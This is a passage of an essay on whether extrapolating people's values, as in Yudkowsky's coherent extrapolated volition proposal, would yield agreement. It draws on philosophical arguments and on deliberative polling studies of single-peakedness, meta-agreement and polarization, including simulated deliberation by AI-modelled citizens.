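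People also tend to assume that better information would lead others to agree with them. A commenter on Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* parodied this attitude, saying that anyone who rejected the commenter's ideology must have had a deprived childhood, missed the necessary mathematics or failed to overcome some neurosis. The parody applies to Parfit's claim that people would come to hold similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, considered the arguments carefully and were free of distorting influences. The claim is interesting only if we can identify distorting influences without looking at people's conclusions. Otherwise we could attribute every remaining disagreement to a distorting influence.

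People with different values may still agree on a plan. Another commenter in the same thread thought that extrapolated people would compromise on a joint utility function instead of trying to conquer each other, since people have become more cooperative over time. Someone replied that the proposal is an algorithm, so it does not automatically continue historical trends. People often cooperate because they need each other or fear the alternative. In an extrapolation, the designers decide what happens if bargaining fails, and a bad choice can reward threats, as Cederborg showed for the moral parliament. Even a successful bargain only settles what the group should do, and the members may still disagree about what would be best.

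A more ambitious argument is that reasoning itself leads agents to the same basic values. It starts with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. Suppose a wanton learns to reason because reasoning helps it find food. Once its reasoning is general enough, it can ask which of its impulses are worth following. It may then prefer to follow conclusions reached by reliable methods, and so stop being a wanton. If such agents also conclude that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, they will agree on at least one important value.

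The earlier steps explain why an agent might want to act on its conclusions, but not why its conclusions should be about suffering. An agent that cares only about paperclips could also examine its impulses, reject unreliable reasoning and so act more consistently. The argument therefore has to assume much of the agreement it is supposed to explain. This assumption is more plausible for humans, who nearly all dislike suffering and feel some sympathy, but then much of their agreement would come from shared psychology.

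### Evidence from deliberative polls

Researchers can observe people after a weekend of discussing an issue, though not after centuries of reflection. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, as a way to reveal what a representative sample of the public would think with more time and information. Organisers interview a random sample, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Participants then answer the original questions again.

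List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, examined nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues, to see whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one line so that each person ranks options lower the further they are from their favourite in either direction.

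Suppose a group is choosing between coal, gas and wind power, which form a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. A third of the group ranks them coal-gas-wind, a third ranks them wind-gas-coal, and a third puts gas first. Gas beats coal by two to one, because only the first third prefers coal, and it beats wind by the same margin. In any single-peaked group with an odd number of members, the middle member's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. If the other option lies to the left of that favourite, the middle member and everyone to the right vote against it. If it lies to the right, the middle member and everyone to the left do.

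Nina, Omar and Pia disagree about their first choice as much as the energy group does, since each option is the favourite of one-third of the people in both groups. But their rankings don't fit a single line, so their majority preferences form a cycle in which each option loses to another in a majority vote.

List and colleagues measure closeness to single-peakedness by S, the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. For the three rescuers, S is 2/3, because Nina's and Omar's rankings fit the line A-B-C but Pia's doesn't. This is the lowest possible value with three options and no ties, and with four options the minimum is 1/3. They measure agreement by squaring the share of people who favour each option and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if everyone has the same favourite, and 1/3 for both the rescuers and the energy group.

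The table gives six of the thirteen issues. The first three had received little public attention before the polls, and the last three had received a lot.

| Issue | S before | S after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 0.515 | 0.803 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Electricity policy, Texas (SWEPCO) | 0.405 | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.369 |
| Electricity policy, Texas (WTU) | 0.374 | 0.496 | 0.543 | 0.276 |
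| New Haven airport | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.501 |
| Australian head of state | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| British monarchy | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.482 | 0.487 |

Across all thirteen issues, S rose by an average of 0.101 while agreement fell by 0.046. Agreement rose on only four issues. List and colleagues conclude that the more people in these polls disagree, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about." In the poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 69 percent of people with a first preference initially favoured new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 29 percent favoured them and 51 percent favoured conservation. Their favourites had become more varied, but more of their rankings fitted a common line.

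They call this meta-agreement. People who discuss energy may realise that the choice is mainly between low cost and a clean environment, see where each option falls between the two, and rank the options by how much they care about cost and the environment. People could also produce single-peaked rankings by copying politicians they support, without understanding the issue any better. The evidence suggests that learning is at least part of the explanation. On the ten issues where the researchers measured knowledge, S rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end, and by 0.052 among those who knew less.

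An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions themselves had an effect. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. In both groups, most or all of the rise in S on tax revenue happened during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

S rose by 0.141 on issues that people had thought little about, but fell by 0.006 on the three prominent ones. The disputes that would matter most to an extrapolation, such as those over religion or abortion, are prominent too. However, S rose by 0.081 on the prominent issues among the better-informed participants, so further learning might still help.

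Before deliberation, each of the thirteen issues already had one option that no majority would reject in favour of another, so none began with a cycle among the leading options. The polls therefore show that deliberation made cycles less likely, but they include no case in which it removed one. Deliberation also changed which option was unbeaten on eight of the issues, so merging people's present views would often have given a different answer from merging their more considered ones.

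More orderly disagreement helps a group that decides by majority, but it helps Yudkowsky's proposal much less. The energy group's majority preferences contain no cycle and gas is the clear winner, yet a third of the members vote against gas in each comparison. Under a rule that requires near-unanimity, the group would still have no answer.

More recent research confirms that deliberation doesn't reliably produce agreement. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that together spanned 32 countries, one about rules for virtual worlds (6,342 respondents) and one about generative AI (1,529 respondents). Randomly assigned control groups answered the survey twice without any briefing or discussion, and their answers consistently moved closer together. People who deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others. The paper also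 cites a review of eighty papers, roughly half of which reported more polarization after deliberation and the rest less.

They also used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much deliberation changed who agreed with whom. It equals 1 if, in every pair of participants, the person more in favour of a proposal before is still more in favour afterwards. The correlation was lower among people who deliberated than in the control groups on 97 percent of the questions in the first poll and 93 percent in the second. Who agrees with whom today may therefore be a poor guide to who would agree after more reflection.

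A third poll, of 617 people in 116 groups, suggests why the result of reflection may depend on the path it takes. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members voiced support for, and this tendency was stronger when members justified their positions well. Even people who hadn't spoken on a topic moved somewhat in the same direction. Since the organisers assigned people to groups at random, two people with the same initial opinion could have ended up with different opinions because they heard different people speak. This poll had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused the changes.

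People's influence on one another may also depend little on how much they know. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, simulated people who repeatedly move towards a weighted average of one another's opinions, and compared the results with data from the experiment America in One Room. The simulation fitted the data better when influence depended on a measure of ego rather than on knowledge. When the simulated people also discussed where candidates stood on the issues, cycles became rarer and S rose. This supports List and colleagues' explanation, although a simulation can only show that the mechanism could work. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, report simulations in which rankings instead approach a looser pattern that allows several tied favourites. They argue that meta-agreement doesn't explain this pattern.

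People may reason together less well when the stakes are higher. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a meta-analysis of citizens' forums, found that reasoning tended to be weaker in forums where participants voted, interest groups were strategically involved, or the outcome had a large influence on policy. A discussion that determined humanity's future would have more influence than any of these forums, so its participants would have strong reasons to argue strategically.

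An AI that extrapolated people's views would have to predict how their discussions would go without holding them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested a modest version of this on a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. It simulated citizens from real respondents' survey records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. Among real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0 to 59.2 percent. Three simulated versions of the panel started at 43.2, 47.0 and 69.5 percent, and all ended below 50 percent after three rounds of debate. The results were similar when the simulated citizens reflected alone. But with a different debate format, all three versions ended between 51 and 54 percent, so which side had the majority depended on the format.
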